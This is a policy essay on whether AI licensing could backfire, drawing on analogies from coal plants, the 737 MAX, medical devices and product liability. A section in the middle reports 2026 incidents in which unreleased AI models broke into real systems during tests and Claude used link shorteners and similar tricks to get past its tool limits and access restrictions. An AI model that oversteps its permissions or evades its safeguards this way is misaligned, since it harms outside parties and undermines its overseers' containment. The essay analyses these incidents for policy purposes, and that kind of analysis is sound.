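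Earlier studies disagreed about that balance. Stavins reports that one, covering 1969 to 1983, found that regulation increased the average age of power plants by more than 22% but mostly found no significant effect of age on emissions. Another concluded that the delay in closing plants had harmed the environment. The coal evidence therefore strongly supports the claim that exemptions keep old equipment in use, but gives weaker support to the claim that a rule with an exemption is worse than no rule.

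### When an upgrade ends the exemption

Congress tried to stop owners from running old plants indefinitely by ending a plant's exemption if the owner made a major modification that increased emissions. Routine maintenance was still allowed, and owners and regulators spent decades arguing over whether particular projects were maintenance or major modifications.

Duke Energy's old plants had deteriorated so badly by the late 1980s that some were often or always out of service. Between 1988 and 2000, the company replaced or redesigned parts of them, in some cases spending several times the whole unit's original cost. Rabinowitsh's *Bringing New Source Review Back* describes how the Supreme Court later ruled against Duke and closed part of the loophole. Detroit Edison, by contrast, wanted to replace failing turbine blades in 2000 with a newer design that would use less fuel and break down less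 often. A regional EPA official decided that this was a major modification, and the company had to promise not to run the plant more than before.

Economists have studied whether the threat of losing the exemption made owners neglect their plants. The EPA began investigating past upgrades in 1998, and the government sued several utilities the next year. A draft study, *The Economic Effects of Vintage Differentiated Regulations* (Bushnell and Wolfram, 2006), used data on nearly 900 coal units to compare plants without scrubbers, which had a lot to lose, with plants that already had them. In one version of the analysis, the plants at risk cut capital spending by 6.1% between 1998 and 2002 relative to the others. Their fuel efficiency did not get measurably worse, and the data ruled out a fall of even 1%. The published version, *Enforcement of vintage differentiated regulations* (Bushnell and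 Wolfram, 2012), also found that enforcement reduced investment, with no discernible effect on emissions.

Coal plant owners put off upgrades to protect their exemption, but over a few years this did not make the plants dirtier. A coal plant can probably go longer without new parts than an AI model can go without a fix. If someone finds a way around a model's safeguards, it can spread online within hours. A developer that needs a new licence to repair the model might leave the flaw unfixed, or add a crude filter that doesn't count as changing the model.

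### The Boeing 737 MAX

The best-known case of a company presenting a new product as an old one is the Boeing 737 MAX. The FAA certified the first 737 in 1967. On 8 March 2017, it approved the MAX, the 12th variant, by amending the old certificate, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). An amended certificate lets the regulator concentrate on what has changed and the manufacturer keep some older features that would not meet the current rules for a new design.

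Boeing also wanted existing 737 pilots to be able to switch to the MAX after a short computer course, without simulator training. Such training is expensive for airlines, and Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if its pilots needed it.

But the MAX did not handle quite like the older 737. Its larger engines could make it unstable in some situations, so Boeing added software called MCAS, which pushed the nose down automatically. At a 2013 meeting, Boeing employees noted that describing MCAS as a new function could lead to more certification work and training. They decided to describe it outside the company as an addition to an existing system, and pilots' manuals later left it out.

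The aircraft had two sensors to measure the angle of its nose against the oncoming air, but MCAS relied on only one at a time. In a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing test pilot took 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activated. Boeing did not tell the FAA this, according to the committee's *Aircraft Certification Reform and Accountability Act Fact Sheet* (2020). It also did not change the design or the training, according to Aviation Week's *Boeing Aware Of Pilot-Response Issues During MAX Certification, Report Finds*.

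On 28 October 2018, a faulty sensor set off MCAS on a Lion Air flight to Jakarta. An extra pilot in the cockpit worked out how to cut power to the controls that MCAS was moving, and the aircraft landed safely. The next day, a different crew took off in the same aircraft without knowing what had solved the problem. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times, and the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019, the same kind of failure brought down an Ethiopian Airlines flight six minutes after take-off, killing 157.

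After an 18-month investigation, the House committee's Democratic staff blamed faulty technical assumptions by Boeing's engineers, a lack of openness by its managers and "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA". Boeing and the FAA both suggested that the certification had complied with the rules, and the committee took this as proof that the rules themselves were flawed. The House's reform bill included sections on amended certificates and pilot training.

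The MAX is better evidence for the critics than Volkswagen's diesels, which would probably have polluted as much without a rule. Boeing kept quiet about MCAS partly because disclosing it would have meant more training and certification work, and pilots who knew about it would have had a better chance of saving their aircraft. The rules were not the only motive, since airlines would want to save on training anyway. Nor does the case show that aviation would be safer without certification, because an unregulated Boeing could have built the same aircraft with even fewer checks. The harm arose because treating an aircraft as "new" cost much more than treating it as "changed", and the regulator relied on the manufacturer to tell it which applied.

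### Medical devices and changes approved in advance

American law makes it easier to sell a medical device if it resembles an older one. Under a 1976 law, a company can usually sell a moderate-risk device if it shows the FDA that the device is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on sale. This is called 510(k) clearance, and it rarely requires a new clinical trial. The older device may have been cleared the same way, so a chain of small differences can lead back to a product from before 1976 that the FDA never reviewed. DePuy's ASR XL, an artificial hip with metal surfaces that rubbed together, was cleared this way in 2005. The company recalled it in 2010 after many patients needed further surgery.

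The system gives companies a reason to stay close to old designs, whatever its overall effect on patients. A company with an unusual but safer device may face a longer and more expensive review than one that copies a mediocre device. But if every small improvement needed a clinical trial, companies would make fewer of them.

The FDA has a partial solution for devices that contain AI. Since December 2022, the law has let companies submit a plan for future changes along with the device. The plan describes the changes, explains how the company will develop and test each one, and assesses the risks. If the FDA approves the plan, the company can make those changes without applying again. For example, the maker of software that finds strokes on brain scans could get permission to retrain it on images from new scanners, as long as the retrained version catches at least as many strokes as the original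 in a fixed test. The plan would not cover a version that failed the test or a new use, such as finding tumours.

This makes it less burdensome to report updates honestly, so companies have less reason to avoid or disguise them. It works best when the company can say in advance what will change and how to measure it. Developers of frontier models often can't, because further training can produce abilities they didn't plan.

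### Which changes to a model would need a new licence?

An AI authority, too, would have to decide when a changed model counts as a new product. Carpenter and Ezell point out that even a newly trained model may be nearly identical to an existing one. The decision also affects what the authority can learn from accidents. If a thousand slightly different versions are in use, it is hard to know whether a failure in one means the others could fail the same way.

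A licence could treat four common changes differently:

| Change | How it could go wrong | Possible treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Safety patch for a known flaw | It weakens another safeguard | Release at once and report it to the authority |
| Further training | The model gains dangerous abilities or loses safeguards | Test it under a plan approved in advance, with a full review if it exceeds set limits |
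| New system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives the model | Behaviour changes for every user at once | Keep a public record, with a review if the change removes a safeguard the licence relied on |
| New model | The dangers are mostly unknown | Full review |

Small changes can greatly affect how a chatbot behaves. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and it began to flatter users and agree with almost anything they said. OpenAI withdrew the update within days. The next month, xAI's chatbot Grok started bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations, which the company blamed on an unauthorised change to the system prompt. Fully reviewing every such change would be impractical, but a rule that ignored them would miss real failures. Developers should also be free to return to an approved version without asking, because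 having to seek permission could delay repairs like OpenAI's.

The European Union has already had to decide when a modified model counts as new. Its AI Act doesn't require approval before release, but it imposes duties on the provider of a general-purpose model, so regulators need to be able to identify the model and its provider. Under the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025, a company that modifies someone else's model becomes the provider of a new one if the modification uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original. If the company can't find out the original figure, it uses a third of the legal threshold for that type of model. For the most powerful category, the threshold is 10^25 operations, and a third of that is about 3.3 × 10^24.

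The rule is easy to apply but a poor measure of danger, because removing a model's safeguards can take a tiny fraction of the computation used to train it. The Commission expected few modifications to reach the threshold at first.

Under the EU's AI Act, whatever the original developer does to a model after the main training run counts as part of the same model's life, and the developer's duties continue throughout. Calling a change an update therefore doesn't exempt it from the rules. However, models already on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, so a developer could gain up to two years by building on an old model instead of starting again.

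### Would developers pass off new models as updates?

The 2023 LessWrong post *Upcoming AI regulations are likely to make for an unsafer world* predicted that companies would pretend a more capable and dangerous model was only a slightly improved old one to avoid expensive recertification. It gave the 737 MAX as its example.

Few developers have faced a rule that is strict for new models and lenient for updates, so there has been little chance to test this. The nearest evidence comes from voluntary commitments. OpenAI used GPT-4.1's classification to justify telling the public less about it. But GPT-4.1 was not clearly more dangerous than the models before it, and no law made reporting on it expensive.

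AI companies also have a strong commercial reason to present a new model as a major change. Boeing's customers wanted an aircraft that felt the same as the last one, while AI developers compete to announce the biggest improvement. A company would struggle to tell customers that its model was a breakthrough while telling the authority that it was a minor update. The authority could also compare the old and new versions by running them on the same tests, which is much easier than comparing two airliners. Passing off a new model as a minor update would work best when the changes don't show up on ordinary tests, or when a company uses the model only internally and doesn't need to advertise it.

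One reader reasonably asked whether the post had named any downside compared with having no regulation. If a developer gets a dangerous model past the authority by calling it an update, the public gets the same model it would have had without licensing, so the licence is useless but not harmful. Licensing makes things worse only if the developer does something less safe to pass the model off as an update. It might leave a new ability out of the documentation, as Boeing did with MCAS, or keep retraining an old model with known faults when a fresh one would be safer. Another reader noted that air travel is heavily regulated and extremely safe despite the MAX.

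### AI models don't last as long as power plants

Stavins expects grandfathering to do more harm the longer a product lasts. Coal boilers can run for half a century, and even cars last long enough that the 1981 limits had several years to backfire. AI models are replaced much faster, so an exempt model is unlikely to dominate the market for decades. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and GPT-5.1 three months later, and by June 2026 it was ready to release GPT-5.6.

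But a delay of a few months matters more when products change this quickly. Suppose a developer has a better model ready every six months and everyone switches as soon as it is released. Without licensing, the model in use has been ready for three months on average. A three-month review doubles that to six months. Bialek and colleagues note that permits for new coal boilers took an average of 496 days between 2002 and 2014. For a boiler that runs for 40 years, that delay raises the average age by only about 7%. Stavins also expects more harm when each generation is much cleaner than the last. The equivalent for AI would be each model being much safer than the last. If each new model is only slightly safer, or is more dangerous because it can do more, the delay does little harm or even helps.

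Frequent reviews could also change what developers build. Huber noticed that approval favours large products, because getting permission for one big nuclear plant costs less than for two small ones. An AI developer might likewise save up its improvements and apply once a year instead of every few months. Each release would be a bigger jump in capability, and the public and the authority would have less chance to learn from smaller steps. Making approval cheap for small changes would reduce this problem.

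A coal plant's owner profits from keeping it open, but an AI company that runs an old model on its own computers usually wants to retire it and use the chips for something better. The company can move all its users to the new model in a day, and a licensing law could require this once a safer replacement was approved. Customers sometimes resist, though. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in ChatGPT, so many users complained that the company brought GPT-4o back for paying customers within days.

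Open-weight models are more like the old boilers. Nobody can switch them off, their owners pay nothing to keep them, and people keep finding new ways around their safeguards. If a licensing requirement blocked or delayed safer open-weight models, people who wanted to run a model on their own machines would keep using the ones they had already downloaded.

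## Would development and use move to where the licence does not reach?

A licensing law can't control open-weight models that people have already downloaded, and developers and users may be able to avoid it in other ways. A developer can use a new model internally for longer before applying for a licence, move its work to another country, or build models that the law exempts, such as those trained with less computation than a set threshold. Users can choose an unlicensed model. This displacement makes AI less safe if the models people move to are dangerous enough to outweigh what the licence achieves elsewhere.

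### How much movement would cancel the benefit?

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the average risk from using AI is 1.0 before the law. The licence lowers the risk of licensed models to 0.5, but unlicensed models have a risk of 4. If a share s of all use moves to unlicensed models, the new average is 0.5(1 − s) + 4s, or 0.5 + 3.5s. The average is the same as before the law if one seventh of use moves, about 14%, and rises to 1.2 if 20% moves.

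The break-even share depends heavily on the other two numbers:

| Risk of licensed models | Risk of unlicensed models | Share of use that cancels the benefit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 | 14% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 33% |
| 0.9 | 4 | 3% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 100% |

The last row matters most for the critics. If unlicensed models are no more dangerous than the models people would have used without the law, displacement can shrink the benefit but can't make things worse overall. The third row supports the critics' case much better, because when a licence achieves little, even a little displacement can make AI less safe overall. The share counts only people who move because of the licence, since someone who already runs an unlicensed model adds the same risk with or without the law.

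Nobody has measured any of these three quantities for an AI licence. Usage figures can show how many people run open-weight models today, but not how many more would if a licence delayed the alternatives. Safety benchmarks compare the models themselves, but Khan and Hadfield-Menell found that the results depend heavily on the scorer, so a ratio like "four times" could take almost any value. The example shows what critics would have to prove, but it is not evidence that a backfire is likely.

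### Longer use inside the company

Any frontier developer could use a model internally without releasing it, and this would be the easiest way to stay outside the licence. A licence that covers only release delays the company's sales but leaves its staff free to use the model. Apollo Research's *Internal Deployment of AI Models and Systems in the EU AI Act* (2025) names autonomous AI research as one of the most consequential uses of such a model. A developer whose unreleased model speeds up its research might not much mind a slow review.

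Staff would work with the model before and after release even without a review, but a review lengthens the time when nobody outside the company can examine it. The delay also frees chips that would otherwise have served customers, and the company could use them to build its next model.

Unreleased models have already harmed outsiders. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) quotes the company's later technical report, which attributed the broadest confirmed role to an "internal-only research model". The same month, Anthropic said that several of its models had gained access to real systems during cybersecurity tests before release. *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (Axios, 2026) reports that these models included Mythos 5 and an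 internal research model.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains how this happened. The company had told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the open internet. As is usual in such tests, the models ran without the cyber safeguards that the company adds before release. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. In August it found a fourth, a break-in from about seven months earlier, in January, that the search had missed. It then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found nothing else as serious.

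In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described milder behaviour. Claude had used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, got around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get past the limits of its browsing tool. Some of the websites belonged to American federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic said the cases it had found so far had minimal real-world effect and were much less severe than the break-ins. According to Southern's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026), Anthropic has since cut off live web access for its internal evaluations.

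The incidents suggest that activity is dangerous in the place where a licence might push it, and that a rule limited to release would not have stopped them. No licence caused them, though, so they aren't evidence that licensing displaces activity. The break-ins took place during safety tests, so an authority that demanded more such tests without saying how to contain them could cause more accidents of this kind.

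Supporters can answer that lawmakers could require approval before a company uses a model internally, not only before it releases one. The tests in the SAFE AI Act would partly do this. But it would be hard to decide when internal use begins, because researchers constantly try out half-trained models and asking permission each time would be impractical. A more workable rule might require approval before a company connects a model to the internet, or lets it change the company's code or run AI research without close supervision.

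### Does the EU's research exemption cover such tests?

European regulators are already arguing about the point at which a rule of this kind begins to apply. The EU's AI Act doesn't require a licence, but it makes developers of the most powerful models assess and reduce the risks. The European Commission's AI Office, which enforces these duties, sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information about the summer's break-ins. Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026) reported that the office wanted to know, among other things, whether the companies run models in environments that the models can't break out of. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the question of whether the law even covers a model that escapes from a test.

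The EU AI Act exempts AI that a company develops and puts into service solely for scientific research and development. It also exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) sets out four ways to read the Act as covering internal use, then tests them against these two exemptions.

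Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, thinks the EU AI Act very clearly doesn't apply to development and testing. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), he said that the law's drafters had not foreseen agents escaping during tests, and that it would be a stretch to treat an escaped agent as one the company had put into service. An unnamed Commission official said, "We won't enforce in the testing phase," but added that the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market. The Commission compares this to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

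The Commission has some support for a broad reading. According to Arnold & Porter's *Generally Speaking* (2025), it considers that a general-purpose model's life begins with the large pre-training run and that the developer's duties apply from then on. That supports the broad reading more for a model that the company later sells than for a research model it never meant to release. Andrš warns companies not to assume that a model is outside the law because it stays in-house. But on the tests themselves, Scannell's reading seems plainer. The exclusion for real-world testing doesn't help the Commission much either, because it concerns tests that a company deliberately runs in the real world, and these models got there by accident.

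*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that the Commission could open formal investigations in December 2026 or January 2027. The fine for breaking the rules can reach 3% of a company's yearly sales. Bloomberg's sources thought the break-ins might count as a failure to assess risk during internal research, despite the exemption.

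Even if the Commission wins, its theory applies only after a model has escaped and done damage. Fines may make companies contain their tests better, but nobody checks the containment beforehand. An American law that required a licence for release and exempted research in similar words would have the same gap.

### Work in other countries

Nora Belrose, an AI researcher, argued in 2023 against a pause in AI development. Belrose expected only some Western countries to adopt one, and argued that this would push AI work toward less careful people and places. Researchers who care least about safety would be the most likely to join laboratories elsewhere, perhaps by working remotely. Governments outside the pause would invest heavily to get ahead while it lasted. Illegal laboratories in the restricted countries could rent computing power abroad, and would presumably spend less on safety than legal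 ones. The pause would become harder to enforce as chips got cheaper.

In one of the stories in *Ways I Expect AI Regulation To Increase Extinction Risk*, Congress shuts down the American AI laboratories after a hit film frightens the public. Some researchers move to India and Australia, which the United States can't pressure because it needs their help against China. Within one to four years, AI is as advanced as it was before the shutdown, but it is being developed in countries that care less about safety. The safety research that Americans did on weak models in the meantime is nearly useless.

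Belrose and 1a3orn both describe rules that stop work, while a licence lets a developer continue if its model passes. Developers should therefore have less reason to leave under licensing, though how much less depends on how long approval takes and how often the authority refuses. A two-year wait for a licence would affect them much as a pause would.

Moving abroad also gains a developer less than it seems to, because a release licence normally applies to whoever sells the model in the country, wherever they built it. The EU's rules already work this way. "A US address does not put a lab outside the EU regulator's reach," the lawyer Elisabetta Righini told The Next Web. A frontier company that left the United States would have to find new data centres and persuade its staff to move, and would still need a licence to serve its American customers.

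A company can also avoid a regulated market by not releasing its model there, which is cheaper than relocating. In July 2024, Meta said it would withhold a forthcoming model that handled both images and text from the EU because it found the regulatory environment too unpredictable. Europeans lost access to the model without Meta relocating its researchers.

Some developers would lose little by moving. A small team that publishes free open-weight models has no American sales to protect. It could publish from abroad, and Americans could still download the model unless the law also restricted that. These developers could include some of the people Belrose worries about, who dislike safety rules and would be glad to avoid them.

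Companies might also keep only the AI abroad. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) describes how a firm could run its models outside the EU and have a person there turn the output into a decision, so that arguably only a human decision reaches Europe. This could leave people less protected, because humans tend to rely too much on AI advice and pass on its mistakes. The EU AI Act's drafters partly anticipated this workaround, and courts have not yet ruled on it.

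Supporters of licensing have two main replies to Belrose. One is that models developed elsewhere may be less capable and so do less harm. A laboratory with fewer chips and fewer experienced people will probably be behind the frontier, and a weak model built by a careless team may be less dangerous than a very powerful one built by a careful team. But this protection shrinks if licensing itself drives money and talent abroad, and it doesn't apply to a foreign laboratory already close to the frontier.

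The other reply is that large training runs are hard to hide. A run of 10^26 operations, the threshold in the 2024 Senate bill, would occupy about 29,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for 100 days if each worked at 40% of its top speed. The chips and their cooling would draw roughly 40 megawatts. A government could find such a site through its electricity use, chip purchases or landlord. This is a good answer to the fear of secret laboratories at home, but not to the risk of a foreign government knowingly hosting the site. It also gets weaker every year, as the cost of reaching any given level of capability falls.

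Belrose's argument seems strong against a long ban in a few countries, but fairly weak against a licence that is granted quickly in a country whose market is too valuable for developers to give up. Nobody knows how many researchers would leave under policies between these two.

### Models built to fit an exemption

Lawmakers have to decide which models need a licence, and developers can design models to fall just outside the line. Yew and colleagues call this "avoision", which means keeping to the letter of a law while defeating its purpose. Their taxonomy sorts the ways a company could do it under the EU's AI Act by what the company targets:

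- **The law's scope.** The company argues that its product is not AI as the Act defines it, or that it never enters the EU market.
- **The exemptions.** It presents commercial work as scientific research, or publishes a model as open source to escape some of the duties.
- **The categories.** It accepts that the law applies but gets its model into a group with lighter duties, for example by staying under the compute threshold.

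Companies and governments have avoided other rules in this way. When the EU began to regulate genetically modified crops, seed producers used radiation and chemicals to create similar plants that didn't legally count as genetically modified. Japan used a research exemption in the international whaling rules to kill about 330 whales a year. Yew and colleagues mostly describe how firms could avoid the EU's AI Act, because they found little documentation of firms doing so. The Act was still new, and companies were working out how to respond.

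The compute threshold is the most obvious rule for developers to get around, because the EU presumes that general-purpose models above it carry systemic risk and regulates them most heavily. A developer could choose a smaller model that performs nearly as well, or spread the training over many devices so that the operations are hard to count. It could also train a large model and then distil it, which means training a small model on the large one's outputs.

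Developers whose models are just above the licensing threshold have the most to gain from getting below it. Yew and colleagues cite estimates that complying with the Act costs up to €400,000 for some systems and can add as much as 17% to development costs. A frontier company would barely notice €400,000 and would lose far more by building a weaker model. For a small company, the same sum could be reason enough to build one. A licence would also cause delay, which could matter more than the cost to companies of any size.

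Training a smaller model to stay below the threshold doesn't necessarily make anyone less safe, because the smaller model may well be less dangerous, which is part of the law's purpose. Distillation is worse, because the company keeps the large model in-house and sells a smaller copy without a review, possibly with most of the large model's abilities. An authority could count the computation used to train the large model toward the small one's total, or require a short capability test for models near the threshold. Researchers could also look for avoidance by checking whether unusually many models fall just below the threshold, as reported incomes sometimes cluster just below the point where a higher tax begins.

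The way a law classifies products can also create a bad incentive. Under the EU's Act, an AI system for schools counts as high-risk, while a general-purpose model that schools happen to use faces fewer requirements. A company therefore has a reason to call its AI tutor a general-purpose model, and Yew and colleagues think this may already be happening. An American licence limited to general-purpose frontier models would reverse the incentive, and companies might describe broad models as specialised.

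Publishing a model's weights would do less to help developers avoid licensing than some critics suppose. The EU waives some duties for open-source models, but not for those with systemic risk, so the developer of a frontier model gains nothing from the exemption. Under most American proposals, publishing the weights would count as a release and need approval. The open-weight models that escaped licensing would mainly be those below the threshold and those from abroad. A careless exemption could still do damage. Yew and colleagues note that a firm might publish a model without its usual safety classifiers, which are separate programs that detect harmful requests or answers.

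### Users who choose unlicensed models

Users could switch models more easily than developers could relocate. In October 2025, the research group Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by about three months on average. As of December 2026, the strongest open-weight models are Chinese and still some months behind, so someone who switches gives up only a few months of progress. If a licence delayed new closed models by three months, the gap could close, at least for a while.

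The short gap also limits what a licence can do about any particular danger. If an authority refuses to license a model because it can help with cyberattacks, an open-weight model with similar capabilities may be available within a year. But a user who switches today gets a somewhat weaker model, which will often be less useful to an attacker.

A person who wants help with a crime would probably choose the model with the weakest safeguards with or without a licensing law, so the law would change little for that person. The users who switch to models outside the licence because of the law are more likely to be ordinary businesses put off by higher prices, delays or refusals. They might get a model that makes more mistakes, and they would have to arrange their own security and updates. They would also lose the monitoring of a closed service, where the company can notice misuse and block the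 account.

Economists have looked for this kind of switching among electricians' customers. In 1981, Sidney Carroll and Robert Gaston compared American states and found that those with stricter licensing tended to have fewer electricians per person, and that those with fewer electricians tended to have more accidental electrocutions. They suggested that when electricians are scarce and expensive, people do the wiring themselves or leave faults unrepaired. Critics of licensing have cited the result since.

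Carroll and Gaston's study is much weaker evidence than its fame suggests. It compared states with each other instead of following what happened when a state changed its law, and states differ in other ways. A rural state might have fewer electricians and also more accidents with farm machinery and power lines. The death figures also don't show who did the wiring, and many people who die of electric shock are at work, some of them electricians.

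Later research hasn't settled the question. Morris Kleiner and Kyoung Won Park studied American electricians from 1992 to 2007 and found that regulation went with higher pay but had no clear effect on electricians' own injuries, which is little evidence about its effect on customers. D. Mark Anderson and colleagues, however, estimated in 2020 that licensing midwives cut deaths among mothers by about 7%, using the different dates on which American states and cities began licensing in the early twentieth century. They counted deaths in the whole population, including any women who turned to unlicensed help because of the law, so in this case at least, displacement didn't cancel the benefit.

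A disaster in 2012 shows how dangerous the unregulated alternative can be. A compounding pharmacy mixes medicines to order for individual patients and, unlike a drug maker, doesn't need the FDA's approval to sell them. The New England Compounding Center in Massachusetts used this status to make an injectable steroid in bulk and ship it around the country. About 14,000 people received injections from three batches that contained fungus. Of these, 753 fell ill, many with meningitis, and 64 died, according to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention.

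Clinics bought from the pharmacy partly because it was cheap, which fits the critics' argument that buyers have a reason to look outside the system if approval makes regulated products expensive or scarce. But the pharmacy could have sold the same contaminated vials in a country with no drug approval. Approval made things worse only for patients whose clinics would otherwise have bought a cleaner product, and nobody has counted them. Enforcement also failed. The pharmacy often ignored state rules requiring a prescription for each patient, and the FDA sent it a warning letter in 2006 but did not shut it down.

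Congress responded in 2013 by letting compounding pharmacies supply hospitals in bulk if they register with the FDA, accept inspections and follow manufacturing standards. They still don't need approval for each drug. An AI law could treat open-weight models in a similar way. Many businesses pay a hosting company to run these models for them. The authority could require large hosts to keep basic safeguards, watch for misuse and report serious incidents. These rules wouldn't cover people who run models on their own hardware, but a business that switched to a hosted open-weight model to save money could keep some protections.

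## Would a licence weaken developers' responsibility and users' caution?

If a licensed model injures someone, the developer could tell a court that the government had already judged the model safe. If the law accepts that as a complete defence, the developer has less to gain from making its models safer than the licence requires. Users may also take less care, because they assume an approved model needs less checking. Either effect could make AI less safe even if no developer games a test or moves abroad.

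### When approval blocks a lawsuit

In the United States, people injured by a product mostly sue under state law, which federal law can override. In two cases a year apart, the Supreme Court reached opposite results on whether FDA approval blocks these suits.

In 1996, a balloon catheter burst in Charles Riegel's artery during heart surgery, and he needed life support and an emergency bypass. The label advised against using the catheter in arteries like his, and the doctor had inflated it beyond the stated limit. Riegel and his wife sued the maker, Medtronic, over the catheter's design and label, among other things. The FDA had approved the catheter after a full review, and the US Supreme Court ruled against the couple in *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008). A 1976 law bars states from adding their own safety "requirements" for medical devices to the federal ones, and the Court decided that this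 also rules out most lawsuits over devices approved after a full review. Patients can still sue if the company broke the FDA's own rules. Justice Antonin Scalia argued that a jury sees the harm a design has done but not the patients who benefited from it. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, the only dissenter, objected that Congress had wanted stricter regulation of the industry, but the Court had given device makers broad immunity.

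Diana Levine, a professional musician, lost her forearm after a clinic injected the anti-nausea drug Phenergan by a risky method and the drug entered an artery. A jury found that the label should have warned more clearly about the method, and awarded her $7.4 million. The manufacturer, Wyeth, argued that the FDA had approved the label. In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), the US Supreme Court upheld the verdict, because Congress had never written a clause overriding state law for drugs, as it had for medical devices, and because Wyeth could have strengthened the warning without waiting for the FDA. At least 20 similar amputations had been reported since the 1960s. The Court added that the FDA had limited resources to monitor 11,000 drugs, and that lawsuits uncover unknown hazards and give companies a reason to disclose them.

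A licence therefore doesn't have to protect developers from lawsuits, but it can do so by accident. In 2011, the Court barred claims like Levine's against makers of generic drugs, because they must copy the original label and can't strengthen it. An AI law that forbade developers to change an approved model without permission might have the same effect, even if it never mentioned lawsuits. Letting developers release safety patches without waiting for approval would reduce this risk and speed up repairs.

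### Did manufacturers take less care?

The most direct evidence that protecting manufacturers from lawsuits lowers safety comes from simple medical devices. In *Regulating the Innovators*, Rogers (2023) studied low-risk devices, such as ventilator tubing, after the FDA stopped requiring clearance before sale. By Rogers's account, manufacturers lost their protection from lawsuits at the same time. Hospitalisations fell by 93% to 97% and deaths by 49% to 69%, relative to those for similar devices whose rules hadn't changed. The share of patents that emphasised safety doubled. Large firms improved most, which fits the legal explanation, because a small firm can go bankrupt instead of paying damages.

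The review and the shield together seem to have backfired, since people were safer with neither than with both. The shield seems to have done the damage. In 2015 the FDA exempted another group of devices from review, whose makers had never had a shield, and safety didn't change. But that result offers little support for licensing, because it also suggests that the review had done little for safety.

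The size of the effect is uncertain because these devices caused an average of only 0.3 deaths a year per type before the change, and the review mainly checked whether a new device resembled an older one. The legal history also casts some doubt on Rogers's explanation. The Supreme Court had ruled in 1996 that this kind of clearance did not block ordinary negligence claims, so devices freed from review after that may have had little protection from lawsuits to lose.

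Manufacturers also responded to the Riegel decision. Gentry and McMichael (2020), in *Responses to Liability Immunization*, found that approvals of devices in high-risk categories then rose relative to those in low-risk categories. Companies seem to have been more willing to take risks they would no longer have to pay for. This doesn't show that patients were worse off, because a risky device can also save the most lives.

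In *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation*, Galasso and Luo (2024) followed 45 leading device companies from 1995 to 2020. After Riegel, lawsuits over fully approved devices fell relative to lawsuits over high-risk devices with only the lighter clearance. When companies faced major lawsuits, the devices they introduced during and after the litigation had fewer reported injuries and deaths than their earlier ones. Galasso and Luo had no figures on how often doctors used each device, so lower use could explain some of the drop in injuries and deaths.

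They also found that lawsuits can keep old products on the market, much as approval rules can. During litigation, which lasted about seven years on average, a sued company was about 40% less likely to apply to sell a new device in the same category. One likely reason is that a redesign can look like an admission that the old product was defective.

### A licence with and without lawsuits

Economists have long argued that safety rules and lawsuits work better together than separately. The classic model comes from *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1983). Lawsuits give companies too little reason to take care, because some victims never sue and a company can't pay more than it owns. Regulation is too lax for the most dangerous companies, because the regulator doesn't know how dangerous each company is and so sets one standard for all.

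Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer which spends x million dollars on safety has a 1/x chance of an accident. An accident does $100 million of harm at the first developer and $900 million at the second, and each expects to pay for 64% of the harm it causes. A developer minimises its safety spending plus expected damages, x + 0.64h/x, by spending 0.8√h million dollars, where h is the harm in millions. The first developer therefore spends $8 million and the second $24 million. Now suppose a licence requires both to spend at least a fixed amount.

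| Rule | Safer developer spends | More dangerous developer spends | Total expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawsuits only | $8 million | $24 million | $50 million |
| $10 million floor, with lawsuits | $10 million | $24 million | $47.5 million |
| $10 million floor, no lawsuits | $10 million | $10 million | $100 million |
| $20 million floor, no lawsuits | $20 million | $20 million | $50 million |

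If developers can still be sued, the licence can only help, because each developer spends either the required amount or what the threat of lawsuits makes worthwhile, whichever is higher. If the licence blocks lawsuits, both developers spend only the required amount, and any requirement below $20 million makes people less safe than they were without a licence.

The liability shield matters less for catastrophes, where the damage could far exceed what a developer can pay. Preventing them has to depend mostly on the licence's minimum safety standards. Lawsuits are more useful against ordinary harms, such as bad medical advice, that a company can afford to pay for.

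Kolstad, Ulen and Johnson (1990), in *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation*, also concluded that regulators should set a lower standard when companies can be sued as well. They studied negligence, where a company pays only if it was careless, and argued that uncertainty distorts how much care companies take. Ewerhart and Schmitz (1998), in a comment under the same title, completed the argument by adding a mild assumption. The advice is sensible but risky to follow if the law is unclear. Congress might set a lenient minimum standard for AI because it expects the threat of lawsuits to make companies take further care, and a court might rule years later that approval blocks those lawsuits. The scope of the 1976 clause on medical devices was in dispute for 32 years, until Riegel.

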